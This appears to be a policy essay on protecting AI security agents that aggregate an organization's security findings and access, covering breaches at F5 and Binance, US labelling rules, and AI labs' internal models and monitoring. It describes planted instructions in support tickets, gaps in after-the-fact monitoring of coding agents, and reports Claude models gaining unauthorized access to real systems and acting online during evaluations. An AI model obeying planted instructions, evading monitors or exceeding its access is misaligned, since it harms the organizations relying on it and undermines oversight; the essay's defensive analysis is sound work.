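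F5 lost something closer to a whole security picture, although it was a picture of a product more than of F5's own network. The company makes BIG-IP, a family of products that manage and protect traffic to applications. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, reported that a nation-state attacker had kept long-term access to the systems where F5's engineers develop BIG-IP and store their technical knowledge. The attacker took parts of the source code, along with information about vulnerabilities that F5 had not yet disclosed. Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had configured or installed their products.

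In its filing on October 15, 2025, F5 stated that it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or would let an attacker run code remotely, and of no active exploitation of its undisclosed flaws. This statement could not cover what the attacker might do later. CISA issued an emergency directive the same day, warning that the stolen code could give the attacker "a technical advantage" (quoted in *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01*, 2025, from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use).

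F5 learned of the intrusion on August 9 and worked out during its investigation what the attacker had taken. The Department of Justice decided in September that a delay in disclosure was warranted, so F5 announced the intrusion 67 days after learning of it. For part of that time, F5 probably knew that an attacker had information about its unfixed flaws, while most of its customers did not. The delay may still have been sensible, since an early announcement could have prompted the attacker to use the flaws before F5 fixed them.

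### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. One of Binance's own AI tools helped them spread through the company.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on October 30, traced the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop, from which the attacker could submit unauthorized withdrawals. Binance found no evidence that anyone had stolen the private keys that control its wallets. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) details the fuller findings that Binance published on November 3.

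The campaign began in June, when an engineer who wanted a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned important information about the engineer and the rest of the developer team.

In September the attackers approached another engineer with a fake job offer. During the second interview, they told the engineer to download an assignment containing malicious code, which Binance's protection software missed. On October 20 they moved from that engineer's computer to two more. By October 29 they had reached critical wallet tools, and they used stolen credentials to start the transfers.

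Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques the attackers used. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the attackers used the tool on October 20 as part of reaching the two additional computers. Segal considers the attack new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps were conventional, including reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and he said that "none of it required a model".

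Neither Greig nor Segal explains what the AI tool could read, or whether the attackers planted instructions for it, used it through an engineer's login, or altered its software. The case therefore fits only loosely under misdirection, and neither account suggests that the tool exposed a security picture. The attackers ultimately needed the ability to have transfers signed, which they got through stolen credentials.

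US agencies, including the FBI, blame a North Korean state group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies any role. The attribution matters for premise 3 only because a state group has the resources to spend months on a single target.

Segal also said that an employee who suspects something went wrong during a secret job interview has a personal reason to keep quiet. He had no information that this happened at Binance, and he benefits from attention to fake interviews because his company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls. Still, the incentive is real. If the employee's login also controls a security agent, the intruder has more time to question the agent while the employee stays quiet.

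The first transfers moved almost $400 million and alerted Binance, but more than nine-tenths of the stolen money left after that. Greig reports that Binance lost time because it had to invent procedures for revoking access while the theft was under way. An organization that plans to contain a compromised AI system by revoking its credentials should probably practise doing so beforehand.

### Official advice on outside models

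An organization that uses a commercial model for security work deliberately opens the supplier route, sending code and configurations to another company because it judges the benefit worth the risk. National cybersecurity agencies began advising on this in spring 2026.

Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* summarizes ten questions that the UK's NCSC published in May for organizations that want to look for vulnerabilities with AI. The questions cover information leakage, the model's permissions, its access to live systems, and how long the provider keeps data. Organizations that use a hosted model should also consider where it physically runs and which country's laws apply.

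The NCSC also warns that finding more vulnerabilities can make an organization less secure if it has no process for fixing them. It seems to be thinking mainly of the burden on staff, but aggregation is another reason. The record of each unfixed flaw stays in the store, where a thief could read it. A company that finds 500 flaws a month and fixes 100 adds 400 unfixed flaws to that store every month, even if its defences improve slightly.

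Most of such a list would probably be of little use to a thief, however, judging by the NCSC's figures. Researchers and vendors registered more than 40,000 vulnerabilities in the main public catalogue in 2025, while CISA recorded only about 400 as newly exploited. These are flaws in published products, and a company's private code might be different. An attacker with the company's network layout could also pick out the few flaws that matter. Still, the number of unfixed findings is a poor measure of how much harm a theft would do.

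*Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, warns that using AI as a service may send source code, intellectual property or other sensitive information to the vendor. It advises organizations to check a supplier's privacy documents, its statements on where data is kept, and any models it gets from other companies. An AI system that looks for vulnerabilities should have its own account with only the permissions it needs, and should run in an isolated environment, ideally with access only to test or development systems.

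This is more cautious than Brockman's advice, though the two are compatible if the "approved access" he recommends is strict enough. Restricting an agent to test systems keeps it from breaking anything important and away from real customer data, but it solves less of the aggregation problem than it might seem to. A good test copy has the same configuration as the original, as AISI's did, so an attack path found in the copy will often work on the real system too.

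Switzerland's NCSC's *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) recommends general measures such as updating systems, controlling access and training staff, but does not discuss what to share with AI suppliers. Neither the Swiss nor the New Zealand agency treats a combination of records as more sensitive than the individual records, and Digital Watch mentions no such advice from the British agency. An organization could follow New Zealand's guidance for each connection, giving the agent no more than each task needs, and still end up with a system that can read almost everything.

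### The missing case

The older thefts are enough to establish premise 3 as worded. Attackers got into collections of security information at all four companies, two of which sell security products. It is less certain that the attackers were after that information. Most of the non-public reports that Mozilla's attacker opened had nothing to do with software security, and the group that broke into Microsoft was attacking several technology companies at the time.

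No one stole a complete security picture from an AI system in any of these incidents. F5 lost a large part of one, but no AI system was involved. Binance's attackers used an AI tool, but apparently not to obtain a security picture. Segal called the Binance attack the first large incident in the public record to raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools.

Such thefts may be rare, or they may not have had time to become public. The systems that OpenAI and Cloudflare describe date from 2026, and older cases often took longer to come out than these systems have existed. Mozilla's disclosure came about a year after the earliest confirmed access. The public learned about Microsoft's database after more than four years, and only because former employees talked to a reporter.

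The lack of public cases so far is only weak evidence that thefts are rare, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 20 organizations have had such a system for half a year on average, that one theft in five becomes public in that time, and that thieves succeed at a rate of 5 per 100 organizations a year. The expected number of public cases is then 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1. If thefts are independent, the probability of seeing no public case is e^−0.1, or about 90%. The table gives the probability of seeing no public case for a theft rate ten times higher and for 200 organizations.

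| Organizations with such a system | Chance of no public case at 5 thefts per 100 a year | Chance of no public case at 50 thefts per 100 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 90% | 37% |
| 200 | 37% | less than 0.01% |

With 20 organizations, silence is only about two and a half times as likely under the low rate as under the high one, so someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should give the low rate a probability of about 71%. With 200 organizations, silence would practically rule out the high rate.

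All of these inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the share of thefts that become public. A thief who questions a security agent through an employee's account may leave records that look like ordinary work, so the owner may never notice. If only one theft in fifty became public, there would be a 37% chance of hearing about none of them, even with 200 organizations and the high rate.

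## Whether to designate the system a high-value asset

Premise 4 is that an organization should protect whatever holds its full security picture more than any single part of that picture. This premise is easy to confuse with three separate claims: that attackers will seek out the system, that the system should carry a formal label, and that the organization should classify the system's contents as secret. An organization can accept any of these and reject the others.

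A high-value target is something an attacker would spend unusual effort to reach, whether or not its owner designates it a high-value asset. Attackers have stolen bug reports and firewall backups, and an AI system that can answer questions about both would be more convenient than either. But CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes numerous US incidents in which intruders used AI agents to work faster and try a wider variety of attack paths. Such intruders have less need for the system's information, though it could still help them avoid detection.

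"High-value asset" is an official US label for a system whose loss would do serious harm, and it brings inspections, deadlines and paperwork. A system can qualify even if it holds nothing a thief would want. For example, an agency that cannot pay pensions without one old computer has enough reason to label that computer.

Secrecy concerns who may know what the system contains. Most companies have no legal power to classify anything, as the rules on classification by compilation show, and imitating those rules would remove much of the system's benefit. For example, OpenAI's agents send each validated finding to the team that owns the code, and that team cannot fix a flaw it isn't allowed to read about. Some systems also need strong protection without much secrecy. A cryptocurrency exchange must guard its withdrawal system closely, but it could probably publish much of the design without losing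 any money.

### The federal high-value asset programme

The White House budget office, OMB, sets the rules for the US government's high-value assets. Under OMB's *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies* (2018), an agency may designate information, or a system that handles it, in one or more of three categories:

- Informational value: the information or system is of high value to the government or its adversaries.
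- Mission essential: the agency cannot perform its primary essential functions on time without it.
- Federal civilian enterprise essential: it serves a critical function in keeping the civilian government as a whole secure and resilient.

Suppose an agency that pays benefits runs a security agent with a findings database and logins to most of its systems. The agent easily fits the informational category, since adversaries would value the findings. It probably isn't mission essential, because the agency could keep paying benefits for weeks with the agent switched off. That would change if the agent also ran the firewalls and no employee still knew how to run them. The enterprise category suits a system shared by many agencies better than an agent used by only one.

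A system needs to fit only one category, so the agency could designate the AI system a high-value asset. But the findings database would probably qualify by itself. The programme therefore supports protecting the AI system, but not the claim in premise 4 that the whole ranks above every part. An earlier OMB memo, M-17-09, came closer to the aggregation argument because it mentioned "unique collections of data (by size or content)" among the things that make an asset valuable to attackers. OMB dropped that wording when it replaced the memo in 2018.

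An agency that designates the system a high-value asset must report it to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), arrange assessments and plan repairs. If an assessment finds problems caused by obsolete technology or a badly flawed design, the agency has a year to produce a plan for updating the system. If the agency decides not to fix a problem, its head must sign a letter accepting the risk. The agency's contracts must also allow the assessments, even for systems that a contractor owns and operates. An agency that rents a model from an AI company might find this last requirement both the hardest to meet and the most useful.

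CISA's *High Value Asset Program Management Office* lists two assessments that CISA must lead every three years for the top tier: an architecture review and a test for weaknesses. For the lower tiers, CISA plans to accept outside assessors or self-assessment. If an AI system's supplier changed the model every three months, the system would run on about a dozen different models between assessments. OMB also expects agencies to monitor their controls continuously, which should partly make up for the long interval.

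As a side effect, each assessment produces another description of the asset's weaknesses. DHS receives these results from across the civilian government, along with the list of which assets matter most, and together they would be very valuable to an adversary.

The 2018 rules still seem to be current. OMB's May memo, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), refers agencies to them for identifying high-value assets, and the White House list of OMB memos from January 2025 to late June 2026 includes no replacement. However, CISA's *High Value Asset Control Overlay*, a collection of documents on security controls for these assets, is now in an archive of material that may not reflect current policy. An agency designating a system today would know which assessments to arrange but would have less guidance on which controls to install.

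The May memo also directs CISA to emphasize high-value assets in its advice on logging. All civilian agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. If an AI agent's logs contain everything it reads, that rule alone could produce a year's worth of copies of the security picture. The logs don't have to contain all of it, because OMB's minimum requirements cover such things as who acted, which data they opened or changed, and how privileges changed. A log can therefore record that an agent opened the firewall rules without reproducing them.

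National security systems, including military and intelligence ones, follow separate rules. CISA suggests that organizations in general use the informational and mission categories. A private company that uses them takes on no legal duties, so the label helps only to the extent that the company attaches protections to it.

### Vulnerability records and the power grid

Another federal label, controlled unclassified information (CUI), applies to information instead of systems. Agencies must protect this information even though it isn't classified. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry for vulnerability information covers material that, if unprotected, "could result in adverse effects to information systems." The National Archives also lists a more specific provisional version for DHS, which covers large parts of a security picture, including the names and versions of applications, details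 of routers, and the connections between systems. Its examples are system inventories and models of an organization's architecture.

Neither version sets a threshold for combined information. The label can bring an AI system's stores and summaries under protection, but an agent's map of the whole network would get the same marking as a ticket about one unpatched server, which can qualify on its own.

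The Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016) applies the rule behind these labels to executive agencies and to organizations that handle such information or operate federal systems for those agencies. A contractor whose agent scans an agency's code would probably have to protect the findings, but OpenAI's list of flaws in its own products would fall outside the rule.

Grid companies have something closer to a written aggregation rule. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, defines "BES Cyber System Information" as information that someone could use to break into or threaten the computers that run the bulk electric system (BES), broadly the high-voltage grid. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) excludes individual pieces that pose no threat by themselves, such as a device name or a single network address "without context", but lists collections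 of network addresses and the network's topology (the layout of its connections) as examples of what the term covers. A proposed revision in the same document keeps this distinction.

NERC's definition exempts an individual address only if it is "without context." If an AI agent notes beside an address that it belongs to a substation controller with an unfixed flaw, the exemption no longer applies. Writing such notes is much of a security agent's work, so the agent would continually turn exempt items into protected ones. The definition also does not specify how many addresses make a collection, so utilities face the same problem that classifiers had with "substantially complete" lists.

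NERC's *Cyber Security — Information Protection* (2021) aims to prevent unauthorized access to this information. Utilities must have a documented programme for protecting it, and Mejia's *CIP-011-3 R1* (2026) lists this requirement among the focus areas for compliance monitoring in 2026. If a utility gave an agent the layout of its control network, the programme would have to cover the agent's findings and notes, and probably any transcripts that the model's supplier keeps.

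The grid rule may also show a drawback of labeling. In 2024, revised standards removed the obstacles to using this information in the cloud, but a commentator on Energy Central reports that utilities aren't doing this significantly more than they were five years earlier. The label could explain this, but so could slow contracts or habit. If the label is the cause, utilities will also keep their records away from the leading AI models, most of which run in the cloud, and some flaws will go unfixed for longer.

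| Label | Who must follow it | Does a combination count for more than its parts? | What it covers in an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-value asset | Civilian federal agencies | Only if the agency or the programme's managers judge that it does | The whole system, if designated |
| Controlled vulnerability information | Federal agencies and organizations handling their information | No | Stores, summaries and transcripts |
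| BES Cyber System Information | Grid companies | Yes, for collections of addresses and network layouts | Stores, summaries and transcripts about grid computers |

### The model, the context, the findings or the access

An organization that wants its own label must choose which part of the system to label. The model is usually the wrong choice, because many other customers may use the same weights and the findings sit in a separate database that the label would not cover. It is the easiest part to label, since it has a name and usually a clear owner. Labelling it does make sense if the organization fine-tuned it on tickets and transcripts, or if the weights are valuable in themselves, as they are at an AI lab.

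A label on the agent's context could limit who may question the agent during a task and where the agent may send its output. After the task ends, the label protects little unless every summary the agent wrote also carries it. Some secure computer systems use a strict version of this rule, called the high-water mark, which gives a program's output the highest label of anything the program has read.

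Labels can spread fast under that rule. Suppose 1% of an organization's documents carry the label and an agent draws on ten random documents for each note it writes. About 10% of the notes then inherit the label (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). If agents write a second round of notes, each from ten first-round notes, 63% inherit it, and in a third round more than 99.9% do. Real agents don't choose documents at random, so labels would spread more slowly where labelled material stays within one project. But somebody would have to remove labels as well as add them, and models have had mixed success at judging which parts of a text are safe to release.

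A label on the stored findings covers the records that last longest and that a thief could use immediately. The owner can limit it to records that describe an attack path or confirm an exploit, and remove it once engineers fix the flaw. Staff would also have to apply it to search indexes, transcripts and copied tickets. The label would not stop an intruder who steals the agent's login from having the agent compile a new security picture.

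A label based on the agent's access would deal with that intruder. The organization would treat all of the agent's logins as one item and assess everything that someone in control of the agent could read or change. It could apply the label on the agent's first day, when the findings store is still empty. Assessing the logins together is difficult because different teams usually approve them one at a time, and there may be no complete list. The label also would not protect a summary that has already left the system.

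Designating the agent's access and its stored findings together as one high-value asset looks like the best choice. The extra protection would then apply both to a thief who copied the database and to an intruder who questioned the agent through an employee's account. The organization would still need contract terms to cover transcripts held by a supplier. OMB's rules seem to allow this, because an agency can designate a system as a whole.

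### Snowden and the system administrator

Senior system administrators have long been able to read most of an organization's files, logs and settings. Their employers vetted them and controlled their accounts, but did not usually designate them high-value assets. This comparison is difficult for premise 4, because a skeptic can fairly ask why software with the same access needs more than vetting and account controls.

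Those controls can fail badly, as Edward Snowden showed in 2013. He had worked for the NSA as a contractor, including as a system administrator, and he gave journalists a large number of classified documents. He had used his broad access to assemble records of many unrelated programmes, and officials later told The New York Times that he had collected material with ordinary web-crawling software.

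In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, said the agency would introduce a two-person rule so that no administrator could handle sensitive data alone. In August he announced a plan to cut the agency's roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90% and automate much of their work. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2016 that the NSA had not fully carried out some of its reforms, including using two-person controls and reducing the number of privileged users.

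Alexander's plan would have reduced the number of people able to do what Snowden did, but the software and whoever controlled it would still have had the same access. An AI security agent takes this approach further.

Unlike an administrator, an agent can run as hundreds of copies, and a planted instruction that works on one copy will probably work on many others. This weakens the two-person rule if both reviewers are copies of the same model. If a forged request fools a human reviewer 10% of the time, it will fool two independent reviewers 1% of the time, but two copies of a model with the same 10% failure rate may both be fooled nearly 10% of the time.

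An agent with stored memory can reproduce all 400 firewall rules it has read, while an administrator would forget most of them. But the agent's memory is also partly an advantage, because the organization can delete the agent's notes and start a clean copy, while it can't make a departing administrator forget what the job taught them.

Logs of an agent's activity can also be much more complete than logs of a person's. A good transcript shows each file the agent opened and what it did next, whereas the NSA had great trouble working out what Snowden had taken. However, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, warns that such logs can be so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract.

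Agents do worst with instructions hidden in data. An administrator who finds the words "send me the firewall rules" in a support ticket will usually wonder who wrote them, but an agent may obey. The guidance also gives an example of an open instruction, in which a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the insider has the authority to make the request.

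The comparison supports protecting an agent's logins at least as strictly as a senior administrator's account, and adding controls against planted instructions and against copies of the agent failing together. Since the administrator could leak much the same security picture, the comparison doesn't justify placing the agent in a higher class.

### What agencies advise on pooled access

The same May 2026 guidance, from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners including CISA and the NSA, contains the clearest official statement of the aggregation worry about AI agents. The agencies note that agentic systems often hold users' prompts, the organization's own data and secrets such as access keys, and that this aggregation "makes agentic AI systems an attractive target for malicious actors".

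That supports the prediction that attackers will seek such systems. The agencies don't argue that the combination deserves a higher label than its parts, and they offer no test for what an agent's combined data would reveal. Their closest recommendation is to analyse an agentic system as a whole, because risks often arise from interactions between components.

Much of their advice would reduce pooling anyway. They recommend the minimum privileges for each task, credentials that expire when the task is done, and separate domains for high-risk agents. They also tell organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most of what OpenAI and Cloudflare describe, since an agent can hardly look for attack paths without sensitive data.

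Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging about agents in cyber defence. It called them a potential "force multiplier" and advised organizations to start with lower-risk uses, then widen the agents' autonomy and privileges as confidence grows, which is much closer to Brockman's advice. The directorate repeated the recommendations on minimum permissions and isolation and referred readers to the May guidance, but did not mention aggregation.

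*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to determine "sensitivity levels of data when aggregated by an agent", a question NIST has not answered. It also asks how to determine whether users are authorized to see the aggregated response. It gives security agents as a possible use case and notes that the sensitivity of security data raises the risk.

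An agent's answer may have no access rule of its own, so it can reveal information the user isn't allowed to see. Suppose an employee may see the staff directory but not the firewall rules or the patch list. The employee asks a security agent which colleague to call about an urgent problem, and the agent replies that the payroll server is exposed and unpatched and names the person who runs it. The agent was allowed to read all three files, and the employee was allowed to question it. The disclosure happened because nobody had decided who could see the combined answer.

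NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which describes a conference session on next steps scheduled for November 10. NIST is separately preparing sets of security controls for AI systems and plans one set for single agents and another for groups of agents, according to its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. When NIST updated the page on October 20, the only outline available for download concerned predictive AI.

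### Objections to a label

Critics can object that labels tend to be applied so widely that they mean little, since officials are more likely to get into trouble for labeling too little than too much. The high-water mark rule makes this worse because it automatically gives a whole system the rating of its most sensitive contents. An organization can limit the label to working attack paths and let it expire once they are repaired, but somebody still has to apply that rule well.

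A high-value label could also help attackers find the AI system, since an intruder who steals the asset inventory would see that it is the organization's most sensitive system. Whether the label reduces risk overall depends partly on how much the added protection lowers attackers' success rate. Suppose that 60% of intruders who get inside the network go for the system and half of those succeed, so 30% succeed overall. If a visible label raises the share who try to 80%, but extra protection cuts their success rate to 30%, the overall rate falls to 24%. If protection cuts their success rate only to 40%, the overall rate rises to 32%, which is worse than having no label. Keeping the list of labels where the agents can't access it would avoid some of this risk, though an intruder could probably recognize a findings database without a label.

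The objection that existing rules on privileged access are enough is harder to answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise handling AI security within established frameworks, not as a separate discipline. A company that limited what each of the agent's logins could access, monitored how the agent used them and required a person to approve large exports would already have most of the benefits of designation.

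Those rules can miss how much total access an agent has, because staff often apply them to one permission at a time. In another of the agencies' examples, an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool connected to the agent gains all of the agent's access. The organization could close this gap without a new label by requiring whoever approves a login to first list everything else the agent can reach, and by making one named person responsible for the agent's total access. A formal label adds more where nobody would otherwise have the authority to refuse a connection, or where a supplier would not accept outside assessments without the label.

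Even then, an organization should not always rank the AI system above every individual piece of security information. An intruder with a single working administrator password may be able to do as much damage as one with the complete set of findings, and can use it without any analysis. A security team that always protected the AI system first might leave that password exposed in an old ticket.

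## AI labs' internal models

An internal model is one that an AI lab uses itself, before release or without any plan to release it. The comparison to a senior system administrator fits an internal model doing security work less well than it fits a bank's security agent, because the internal model may be better at finding attack paths than any model an outsider can rent and may run with fewer safeguards than customers get. It may also help defend the computers that hold its own weights, which thieves would want even if the lab had no security findings. A bank that rents a model over the internet doesn't hold the weights, so an intruder in its network cannot find them there.

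### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. Staff used it widely for research, model training, deployment safeguards and security, and it sometimes ran without a human operator. As with its other frontier models, Anthropic used it internally before selling it, so for a while the company's defenders had a stronger Claude model than any customer, including attackers posing as customers.

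Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) repeats this account and adds an inventory that includes models used only within the company. Those models produced training data or supported research. None was more capable than Opus 4.6 or had comparable access to the company's systems.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered an unreleased system called Model 2 alongside Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell.

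Axios does not list security work among the uses of Model 2, though it was among those of Opus 4.6. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If the lab cannot measure the model's capabilities, it also cannot say how much an intruder would gain by taking control of it.

Labs sometimes remove safeguards on purpose. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and that a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by AISI, Mythos 5 also ran without these safeguards and took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic attributes the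 incidents partly to an operational security failure and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

None of those models was guarding anything, but a security agent may need similar freedom because a model that refuses to write exploits cannot reproduce a suspected flaw. A thief who controlled that agent would have both the lab's security picture and a model that would act on it.

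### Watching the agents

In February, Anthropic's main check on its internal coding agents was a supervising model, Claude Opus 4.5. It reviewed at least 10% of the agents' code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. Each review also covered everything the agent had done earlier in the session.

Suppose an agent copies a list of unfixed flaws to the wrong place and then runs 20 more commands. If each command has an independent 10% chance of triggering a check, the chance that at least one check covers the leak is 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 89%. If the leak is the agent's last command, the chance is 10%. The supervisor would still have to recognize the problem. It recognized 91% of 187 invented attacks.

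This monitoring took place after the fact. That works fairly well against sabotaged code, which engineers can remove, but nobody can take back a list that has left the company. Employees usually saw commands that were not on their approved lists before those commands ran, but Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple disguises, probably because almost every command was harmless and people stopped looking closely. Most users also let the agent change code without asking.

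The August report lists a review before a model goes into internal use, as well as sandboxing and blocking classifiers, which can stop an action before it happens. It also separates reversible threats from internal use from irreversible ones. The theft of a security picture falls between the two, since the lab can undo only part of the damage.

Monitoring also creates another collection, made up of transcripts and summaries. In February the supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered out common false alarms and summarized the remaining transcripts, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts in full. Some employees had opted out, for example because they handled user data that needed more privacy than the monitor could provide. Transcripts of security work seem to raise the same problem. Anthropic's description of the monitoring does not mention how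 long the company keeps the transcripts and summaries, or who can search them.

### Controls designed for very large files

Anthropic's February report gives more detail on the security of the weights and lists ten notable controls. The company designed the programme to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded state attackers with new methods of intrusion and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic said that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

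Several controls depend on the size of the weights, which run to multiple terabytes. If a lab limited outgoing traffic from a sensitive network to one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Cloudflare's store of 13,841 findings, at 2,000 characters each, would come to about 28 megabytes and at that rate could be copied out in half a minute.

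| Control on the weights | Likely effect on a thief who wants security findings |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on how fast data can leave | Almost none, because the findings are small |
| Approval by a second employee | Good against bulk exports, impractical each time an agent reads a record |
| No copies of the weights outside approved storage | None unless the software can also recognize findings, which are ordinary text |
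| Hardware security keys and approved devices | Stops most uses of a stolen password |
| Sensitive operations only from approved networks | Stops a stolen login used from outside, but not an intruder on an employee's computer |

The second-employee rule covers the weights "and other sensitive resources". The account of weight security does not specify these resources, but they could include a findings database or a security agent's logins. Anthropic redacted some of the text about this rule, so it may well have protections that it prefers not to describe.

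Anthropic has a partial check against excessive redaction. It shares the redacted parts of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report with its internal Stress-Testing Team and some outside reviewers, and asks them whether the redactions are appropriate. The reviewers can object, but the report gives them no power to overrule the company.

### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND proposed a common scale for this kind of protection, with five levels defined by the attackers a lab should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals who attack whatever is easy. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the standard operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 covers those agencies' top-priority operations. Anthropic's February programme resembles level 3, except that it does not cover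 the best-placed insiders.

RAND thought that labs could not reach level 5 without new technology and help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since been working on how a lab could reach that level.

RAND's security levels describe attackers, so a lab could in principle apply them to its security picture too, but RAND chose the measures for protecting weights. A lab can keep weights on a few isolated machines because only a few programs need to read them, whereas security findings have to reach the engineers who will fix the flaws, often in dozens of teams. If a lab moved its weights to level 5 but left its findings in an ordinary issue tracker, a state attacker could break into the tracker first and search it for a flaw that could help them reach the weights.

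Kerckhoffs's principle limits this argument. A lab has not reached level 5 if its weights are safe only while its network layout stays secret. Only records describing unfixed flaws that could help an attacker reach the weights need protection comparable to the weights themselves, and these are probably a small share of the total.

### Who else should know

Two research groups argued in 2025 that labs should not decide alone how to manage their internal models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, recommended that labs tell the government about the capabilities and safeguards of these systems. Apollo Research, in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, focused on governance within the lab, proposing written rules on which staff and systems may use an internal model and for what, enforced by an oversight board.

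Apollo's rules address the aggregation problem more directly, because a list of everything an internal model can access would show when separate permissions together give it the whole security picture. Reporting to the government would help outsiders judge whether a lab is careful, but it would also create another collection of sensitive information, covering several labs' models and defences, that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

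METR, which evaluates AI models, has done a limited outside review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and expect later reviews to have different terms. This kind of review can find gaps in a lab's reasoning, but the reviewers had no independent way to check what an agent could access.

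VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". IAPS's idea may therefore already exist in some form, though without published rules showing whether the reviews cover security agents and their records.

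### Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission through an Anthropic vendor's environment. At the time, Anthropic offered the model only to selected organizations because of its ability to find vulnerabilities. The company said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access affected its own systems.

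The group reportedly used the model, which does not require a copy of the weights. Limits on outgoing data would not have helped, because a model's answers are as small as any other text. The group apparently did not obtain anyone's security picture, but the case shows that people outside a lab can get access to a restricted model through a supplier. If the intruders had gained the same access to an agent connected to the lab's own systems, they could have asked it about those systems.

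### Weaknesses in everyone's encryption

A lab's models also produce findings about other people's systems. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot fix them, and organizations have to move to different cryptography. The US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, do not have the same weaknesses. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

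The labs restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. A rival could combine these seemingly harmless dates with what is known about each lab's models to estimate how capable a model has to be to find the same thing. The judge in *Halperin* seems to have had a similar worry about dated study titles.

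Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company seems to decide case by case, publishing a weakness if nobody depends on the broken design and restricting it if many people do. This is closer to Quist's advice to find and protect the key piece than to a rule of keeping the whole collection secret.

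Restricting the documents is not enough to protect the findings, because the model that found a weakness can probably find it again. A thief with the weights, or with an employee's login to the model, may not need the paper. To address this, the companies are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards on internal models depart from labs' usual tendency to restrict their own staff less.

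### The request to pause

VandeHei said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that their work on the relevant mathematics was going much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it.

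The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. A smaller team gives thieves fewer accounts to attack. If each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance of at least one loss is 39% for 500 people and 1% for ten. But a small team reduces the risk by less than this if several hundred other employees can still put the same questions to the same model.

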